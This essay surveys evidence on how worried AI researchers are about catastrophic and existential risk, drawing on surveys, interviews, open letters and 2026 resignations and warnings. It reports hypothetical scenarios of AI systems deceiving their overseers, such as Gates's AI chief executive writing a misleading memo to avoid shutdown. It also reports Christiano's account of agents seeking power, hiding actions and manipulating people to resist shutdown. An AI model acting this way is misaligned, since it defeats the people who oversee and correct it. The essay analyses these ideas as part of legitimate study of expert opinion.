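In June, the University of Queensland (2026) reported on a study in which researchers there and at MIT asked experts to assess 24 categories of risk from AI. The experts judged that five of the categories each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if society adopted practical safeguards over the next five years. According to MIT Sloan, the study involved 272 experts from several countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see the group's answers and can revise their own.

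These percentages aren't comparable to the 5% from ESPAI. The catastrophes included financial and societal harms, such as an authoritarian takeover, and the examples of causes included people using AI to hack systems or design biological weapons, as well as AI systems with goals of their own. Someone could therefore consider a catastrophe of this kind very likely and human extinction almost impossible.

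The latest survey to make news asked AI researchers what they want done about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in Digital Journal on 7 November 2026, reported that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The article presented this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

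In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. The rise from 35% to more than half in 2026 would be a striking change of opinion only if the same kind of people had answered the same question. The 2023 question was about all AI progress, and respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher might want slower work on a few giant systems but faster progress in the rest of AI.

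Support for a slowdown also doesn't show why people want one, since they may fear extinction, losing their jobs, or threats to the security of computer networks. And "AI researchers" in a headline could mean a random sample of conference authors or a group of volunteers who already cared about the subject. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, that kind of difference tripled the estimated chance of catastrophe.

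## Surveys and interviews that asked researchers what worries them

People will estimate the probability of a danger even if they never think about it, but when asked what worries them, they give something closer to a ranking. That ranking depends on how bad they think a danger is, how soon they expect it, whether anyone can do anything about it, and whether it comes to mind at all. Extinction could rank low because researchers think it very unlikely, or because they think it fairly likely but have more immediate worries.

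Researchers' answers also depend on the format of the question. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked several thousand AI researchers about the harms of AI. When the researchers could tick any number of harms on a list, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. When they had to write down the one thing that worried them most, only 9% of those who answered mentioned it. Roughly two-thirds therefore saw misinformation as a real harm but worried more about something else, and some researchers may see extinction the same way.

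### What 3,718 researchers wrote down

The UCL team described its survey, probably the largest of AI researchers so far, in a paper published in March 2026. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, started from 43,325 AI papers that had appeared on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They found 165,226 authors and e-mailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, about 4% of the number they had sent out. (The response rate of 7.6% in the paper counts everyone who started the survey.)

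This group is broader than the conference authors who took ESPAI. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI, although three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI. The survey was available only in English, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful and read them instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51 before sorting the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The main coder acknowledged that the sorting involved subjective judgement (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

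The table lists the four most common categories and those closest to the usual claim about superintelligence.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
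| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | People using AI to influence or control others |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |
| Fraud | 0.9% | Scams and deception |

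The often-quoted figure of 3% for existential risk is correct, and comes to about 126 people. But it undercounts people whose main worry was AI beyond human control, because some of them are in neighbouring categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. Since one answer can be in several categories, the share in at least one of the five is between 4% and 12%. Some of those answers probably concern ordinary software, such as a program that helps make important decisions without anyone knowing whether it serves people's interests. Karanam also warns that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

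O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their own results make this doubtful, since 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey didn't define, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who agreed worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, so most people who expected such machines evidently worried more about something else.

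None of the categories covered AI systems that exploit people for their own ends. Manipulation comes closest, with about 70 answers, but the paper's example is large-scale political manipulation, which politicians normally direct. Fraud also requires a person to commit it. One respondent complained about exploitation by companies, citing the "predatory nature" of the way they collect training data from millions of creators. Another wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and feared people who use much less intelligent AI for their own benefit. These researchers' worry was much like Wiener's in 1950, that people would use machines against other people.

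Tech Brew points out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The survey therefore can't show what researchers thought after the rapid progress of the next two years.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had longer conversations with fewer people. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and published 83 of the transcripts on a website called *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

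Gates asked researchers what excited and worried them about AI, then asked their opinion of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates illustrated them with an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximize profit and try not to exploit people. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. Since it needs their approval, it gives them a one-page memo that leaves out some of what they should know. Here an AI system manipulates people to serve its own goal, which is closer to exploitation by AI than anything in the UCL categories.

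At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted the argument about faulty goals, and 55 accepted the argument about shutdown. But 58 people rejected the argument about goals at some point, so at least 18 both accepted and rejected it. Some who rejected it thought that developers would test systems before using them, or would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Others pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too. Seventeen said they were more worried about people misusing AI.

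About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument about faulty goals. Researchers evidently did not need to belong to the safety community to find the argument reasonable, though all thirty had just heard it from someone who took it seriously.

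When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. This supports part of Dietterich's objection to ESPAI, that asking about a danger can promote the idea of it. However, an hour's conversation influences people much more than one survey question, and some of the researchers may not have become more worried.

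### Tools or agents

Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship about AI risk, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned them into nine statements for a survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the answers of 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 on the mailing list. Most people on the list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship.

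| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
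| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off, and that others exaggerated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, favoured more caution, and were more likely to work on safety. These are tendencies, and many respondents held views from both clusters.

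In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract says 78%). Safety researchers were less than a tenth of the sample, too few to explain the high figure, so about three-quarters of the other respondents must have agreed as well. But respondents could agree with the statement without being worried themselves. Since 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statement about concern also doesn't mention superintelligence or exploitation.

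Another, more important error in the abstract is the claim that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. 63% had either never heard of it or "only heard of" it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Experts who didn't know the term may still have been familiar with the idea, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

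Field suggests that many sceptics doubt the danger because they don't know the literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field asked respondents to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general, and their opinions hardly changed. That is some evidence that ignorance isn't the main explanation, though people can't learn much from one short passage.

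### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own work

By 2025, Field had turned to a narrower subject, the use of AI to do AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

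Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The underlying idea is Good's intelligence explosion. In 18 interviews, people said that such automation would make every other risk worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. The concerns that the paper counts do not include exploitation of people by AI systems.

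Twenty out of 25 is a high proportion, but the interviewers had sought out people interested in the subject. They found seven through searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also asked directly how the risks of automated AI research compared with other risks. Field and colleagues say they make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

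Sixteen interviewees were sceptical of explosive growth for technical reasons, and at least 11 of them must also have ranked the risk among the worst.

The difference between frontier companies and universities is the most useful finding for the history of the worry. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company reported regular discussions of AI that improves itself and said the company encouraged them. Academics had often given the subject little thought. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that raising such ideas in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

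If embarrassment keeps academics quiet, their papers will understate how worried they are. But embarrassment can't fully explain their silence, because few of the UCL team's respondents named existential risk even in a questionnaire, with no colleagues listening.

The UCL team found that the share for existential risk was as low in industry as in academia. This seems to contradict the interviews, but the survey's "industry" category covers any company that employs AI researchers, and probably only a small fraction of those respondents worked at a frontier laboratory. Machine-learning researchers at a bank, for example, may have more in common with academics than with researchers at OpenAI.

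Field's interviewees offered three explanations for the divide, which Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, summarizes:

- People who believe in very powerful AI are more likely to join the companies trying to build it.
- Staff at those companies have watched AI progress exceed expectations at first hand.
- The companies have to impress investors, so they have reason to exaggerate.

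The staff's worry deserves extra weight if they have better evidence, but the divide is weaker evidence of danger if believers join the companies or the companies exaggerate. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and all three may be true.

### A worry of the field or of a group within it

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the concern comes from a distinct community. It describes how several overlapping groups have merged since the early 2000s around a shared interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). The paper calls the result an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

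They studied how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a club that reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers about how to make them safer. Members like this work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so a journalist could interview worried people at all three and still hear from only one community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) refers, in its summary of the study, to the "outsized policy sway of a relatively small group".

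Ahmed and colleagues' study explains how a minority's worry could be mistaken for the whole profession's, but it doesn't establish that only a minority is worried. They investigated how the AI safety community works and did not count worried researchers outside it. Turing, Wiener and Good also wrote their warnings decades before that community existed.

The surveys suggest that the community differs from other researchers mostly in having a detailed theory. Most of Field's respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, and only a small minority of the UCL respondents put advanced AI first. The vaguer belief that AI might lead to disaster is much more widespread, as the typical estimate of 5% in ESPAI shows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia,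 which may be one reason so many academics never learned the theory.

The people asking the questions are not neutral either. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, focuses on existential risk, and AI safety fellowships funded both of Field's studies. O'Donovan and colleagues work in a department that studies science and technology as social activities, and they cite Ahmed's study when they criticize AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones. Each team found roughly what one might have expected. The results may still be right, but this is a reason to look at what people could say in answer to each question.

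### How far the results agree with the probability surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's findings are less valuable because it asked experts for probabilities, which hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Yet the two surveys found largely the same top worries among researchers. Misinformation and malicious use ranked above AI with the wrong goals in both the UCL survey and the scenarios that Grace and colleagues asked about in ESPAI.

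It is harder to reconcile the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance with the 3.4% of UCL answers that mentioned existential risk. If the UCL respondents would have given the same probabilities, about two-thirds of that 38% would have put something else first, even if it included all 12% whose answers fell in the five categories about advanced AI. This seems strange, because a 10% chance of human extinction is an enormous danger.

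One possible explanation is that they didn't really believe in it, and wrote 10% because the survey asked for a number. Another is that people don't worry in proportion to probability and harm. Someone may know that heart disease is quite likely to kill them and still worry more about losing their job next month. The samples also differed, and the UCL group included more people who only apply AI. Neither survey asked the same people both questions, so nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

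Some researchers are also both hopeful and worried. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. A researcher could hold that view and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, if they thought the other possible outcomes were good enough.

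*Why They're Worried* (2023) interviewed experts who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter described existential risks, but it found that the signatories interviewed did not definitively share that concern. James Koppel worried most about existential risk, while others were more disturbed by what AI was already doing.

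## Open letters, joint statements and public warnings since 2015

Thousands of AI researchers have signed open letters since 2015. Unlike survey respondents, who are anonymous, signatories know that colleagues, employers and journalists will see their names. The earliest letters were so mild that even people who thought the fear of superintelligence was overblown signed them, but news reports often treat the signatures as proof that the profession shares that fear.

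### Two texts that nearly everyone could sign

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks to humanity, drafted the first letter, *AI Open Letter*, and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. The signers wanted society to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and considered research on making AI systems robust and beneficial "both important and timely".

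The letter is four paragraphs long and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. It calls for AI systems that do what people want, a goal that could apply even to simple systems such as spam filters. The fear of losing control appears only in the attached twelve-page list of research topics, which quotes Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, on the possibility that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" if superintelligences arise that don't act as people wish.

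*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, put the number of AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers at over 70, including Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig, Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind. By the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, and the total later passed 8,000. Signers described their own occupations, so nobody knows exactly how many were AI researchers.

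Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a threat to humanity's existence and people like Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the danger was damaging the field's reputation. Etzioni signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, who eight years later declined to take ESPAI because he found its questions too "AI-doomer". A signature on the 2015 letter is therefore poor evidence that the signer feared superintelligence. It may not even show that the signer was very worried, since few researchers object to a call for more research in their own field. Within days of the letter, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund the kind of work it recommended.

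From 5 to 8 January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought more than a hundred people to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes how they split into groups to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on". The organizers kept only principles that at least 90% of those present supported, which left 23.

The Asilomar AI Principles go further than the 2015 letter. They call for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves, and for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", but only in proportion to the expected impact of those risks. Someone could therefore sign the second of these whether they thought the risk was one in three or zero, since a risk of zero would require no planning.

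The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* reports 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from other people, so researchers made up 31% of the signers. None of the other five texts discussed here has a published split between researchers and other signers, and the larger totals that came later may also include many people who are not researchers.

### A pause, a sentence and a ban

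On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a much more urgent letter. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The drafters expressed their fears as questions, asking whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate every job, develop nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and risk "loss of control of our civilization". Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

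The letter's four questions each gave people a different reason to sign, and later interviews with signers found that not all of them worried about existential risk. Early versions of the list also included a few people who had not signed, among them Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter.

Organizers can catch most such forgeries with simple checks. For the 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) describes an e-mail check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member. The institute marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. These checks establish that a real person signed, but not the person's reasons for signing.

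The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, later a co-author of Field's interviews on automating AI research, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter to win broader agreement. The signatories call for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they don't explain how extinction would happen or how likely it is. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that misinformation, cyberattacks and malicious use were urgent risks too.

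The first signers included over 100 professors of AI (Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio among them), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the musician Grimes. The more informative signers for the history of the profession are Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. They had never said that the danger was impossible, so they may not have changed their minds, but it is hard to imagine them signing a sentence about extinction in 2009.

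In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence went further, calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Its preamble lists concerns including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom, dignity and control, and possible extinction.

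Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. *AI Safety Briefing*, an anonymous campaign document, puts the number of signers at more than 136,000. That is more than seven times the number of conference authors Grace and colleagues reached for ESPAI in 2023, so the great majority of signers were presumably members of the public. The statement is good evidence that a ban has popular support and that a few very eminent researchers want one, but it doesn't show what the rest of the profession thinks.

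### The employees' statement of July 2026

All the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were employees of frontier AI companies. The published version has 1,171 names, but Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, gave the number as about 1,337.

The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a "real risk" that progress would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", which is essentially I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The signers who build AI systems included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan of Google, who had helped devise the off-switch game.

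The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so someone who hoped that nobody would ever use the tools could still sign.

Seventy-six signers added personal comments, which give an unusual view of why people signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival depended on coordination. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wanted American support for the sake of "the liberties of the free world" and general prosperity. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly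 to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. All four are counted among the 1,171 signers, but only Gao's comment clearly expresses a fear that people might not survive.

### How the wording changed

The table gives the main request in each text and the gravest danger it names.

| Text | Main request | Gravest danger named |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | "Potential pitfalls" |
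| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Support for 23 principles | "Catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the largest systems | Nonhuman minds replacing people, and loss of control of civilization |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | Extinction |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban, with conditions for lifting it | Possible human extinction |
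| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Systems that people cannot understand or control |

The language became much stronger between 2015 and 2023, as drafters changed what they asked people to sign and it became easier to voice such warnings in public. The median estimate in ESPAI didn't change, so the stronger language shouldn't be taken as a measure of what researchers believed.

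The 2026 text is milder than the 2023 sentence, even though its signers had seen far more capable systems. It had to be acceptable to people still building those systems, and its signers were making a practical request of a government. A signer could hold Gao's view or a much calmer one, so the milder wording isn't evidence that the worry had faded.

None of the six texts warns that AI systems might exploit people. The pause letter comes closest when it mentions propaganda, but a person could easily be responsible for that. In 2025 the signers listed a loss of dignity, which exploited people might well suffer, but so might people living under any ordinary tyranny. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song of Meta writes about AI agents "exploiting real-world software vulnerabilities", using the word in its computer-security sense.

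Drafters probably left out exploitation because they wanted many signatures. Everybody opposes extinction, and it needs no theory to explain it. To warn of exploitation, drafters would have to say what a superintelligence might want from people, and the signers would start to disagree.

### What a signature proves

Signing a text shows that a person was willing to be associated with its words on a particular date. A reader can conclude that the person was worried about a superintelligence escaping control only if the text states that worry, and the texts from 2015 and May 2023 did not.

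Signature totals are also hard to interpret because signers choose themselves, and organizers almost never publish how many people they asked. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be 12% of those at the frontier companies who might reasonably have signed if there were 10,000 such employees, but 39% if there were only 3,000. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been away, or not wanted to ask this particular government for anything.

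Social pressure can also lower or raise the number of signatures. The fear of ridicule that Field's academics described would discourage people from signing, but a junior engineer who sees the chief executive's name at the top of a list may feel pressure to add their own. A long list is therefore best treated as evidence that a view has become respectable and that a certain number of named people hold something like it.

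Open letters have an advantage over surveys because readers can identify the signers and check whether they do technical research, what else they have said, and what they stand to gain.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

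Coxon did not accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of faking their safety work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the work was inadequate to the pressure around it. Researchers could see the hazard but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood it well and were "locked in a race to get there first".

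Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within about an hour and a half. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His warning was about future systems. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the present risk low.

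Other current and former employees of the leading companies agreed publicly over the next two days. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several more statements. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, whose theorems about power had appeared five years earlier, had left Google DeepMind in June. He wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

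Marks, Wang and Turner described their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, so their posts are more useful than a signature alone. They had worked with these colleagues and heard what they said at lunch. But people tend to have colleagues who think as they do, particularly on a safety team, and none of the three reported how many colleagues held each opinion. Their posts are consistent with Field's 2025 interviews with staff at frontier companies, but they are not evidence of what researchers elsewhere think.

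Collecting these posts also made opinion look more uniform than it was. Zeteo's headline describes nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know what probability he put on literal extinction, though he thought AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways and found the pace terrifying.

The same confusion affected the numbers. Nolan compares Hubinger's 10% with the 2022 round of ESPAI, in which researchers' median estimate for humanity losing control of AI was also 10%. The ESPAI question had no time limit and included disempowerment that leaves people alive, whereas Hubinger meant everyone dead within ten years, so his estimate is far more alarming. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that people who quote a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization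 or a loss of human control.

Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction. A month earlier he had told CNN it was 10% to 20%, and added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Christiano on losing control

Paul Christiano published a more detailed warning on 9 September. He had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, which ran the GPT-4 test that Harari misdescribed. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano had long expected events to unfold more gradually. His change of mind is therefore more informative than another warning from someone who had always expected the worst.

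Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs and were not based on a precise model.

He gave two reasons. First, AI might soon do all the work of AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. He thought algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this possibility was more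 than theoretical. If people built a superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, after which "most people could die".

He estimated the chance of losing control, which could lead to mass death, so his 15% and Hubinger's figure can't be compared as if both were forecasts of extinction. Christiano gave another number in a November interview, which Patel (2026) summarizes in *Paul Christiano*. He saw a one in three chance that, on the current path and without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is a forecast of what a system could do, whereas the 4% he gave two months earlier was his estimate that control would actually be lost, after allowing for everything that might prevent it.

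Also in November, Christiano came closer to describing exploitation than any of the six joint texts. In a Toronto lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI system resisting human control could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the system down, it could spread confusion until ordinary people couldn't tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

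This would be manipulation for the system's own ends. Whether it would also be exploitation depends on the people involved. A general who accepts the system's help in seizing power, knowing what he is dealing with, has made a bargain. But if the system persuades a frightened crowd to block the road to a data centre, it is using them for a purpose they would reject if they understood it. Even then, the people are a means of avoiding shutdown, and Christiano was writing about how hard it would be to regain control.

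### Whether the warnings serve the people who give them

Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful and investors may want a share of it. Fortune's report mentions sceptics who see the companies' own warnings this way. The timing in 2026 did not reassure them. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

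A related charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies help to write the rules that govern them and use those rules to keep out competitors. For example, if a government required every developer of a large model to hold a licence costing $50 million a year, OpenAI could easily pay but a start-up with ten employees could not. Several newspapers raised the possibility of regulatory capture after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that some of the people publicising the danger had "poured billions of dollars into these companies".

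People who call for a halt to AI development may also have something to gain. Musk signed the pause letter the same year he founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, and a six-month pause would have given a new company time to catch up. Even people with nothing to sell may benefit, since non-profits cite the danger to raise money and safety researchers depend on it for grants.

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and speak more fearfully in private. If so, public statements understate the worry, though outsiders cannot check private conversations. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of everybody getting through this alive. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the share sale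 had made them rich.

It is fair to question a promise, since making one requires no sacrifice, but Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry altogether. Hubinger's post is also hard to explain as advertising. A company that wants to look powerful may gain from saying that its product is dangerous, but it gains little when its head of alignment science announces that there is no plan for controlling its next product.

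The theory is most persuasive about chief executives, and about companies that issue statements on a distant danger without calling for anything inconvenient. It explains much less about Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, or about university professors who hold no shares. It also doesn't explain the worry that conference authors expressed anonymously in ESPAI, since most had no stake in a frontier company.

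A person can also sincerely hold a belief that they have a financial interest in. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company partly because they were already worried about advanced AI, so the worry helped create their financial interest.

The LessWrong post *AI 185 Preference Cascade* offers a different explanation for the many warnings in September. In a preference cascade, people who have been hiding an opinion discover that others share it, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. This fits what Field's academics said about fear of ridicule, and if it is right, much of the worry predated the posts. But a cascade can also draw in people who had no firm opinion until everyone around them seemed to have one. The posts from that week don't show who was in which group, though answers people gave in private before September 2026 can at least show that the worry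 already existed.

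## AI researchers who argue that the worry is mistaken

Some of the most accomplished AI researchers have said publicly that fears of superintelligence are mistaken. Arthur Samuel said so in his 1960 reply to Wiener, and the argument revived after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. These researchers' articles and interviews are better evidence of what they think and why than open letters, which leave them out, or surveys, which report them only as a percentage.

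### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, didn't trust the surveys in Bostrom's book and organized his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, the questionnaire had only one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", and asked "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

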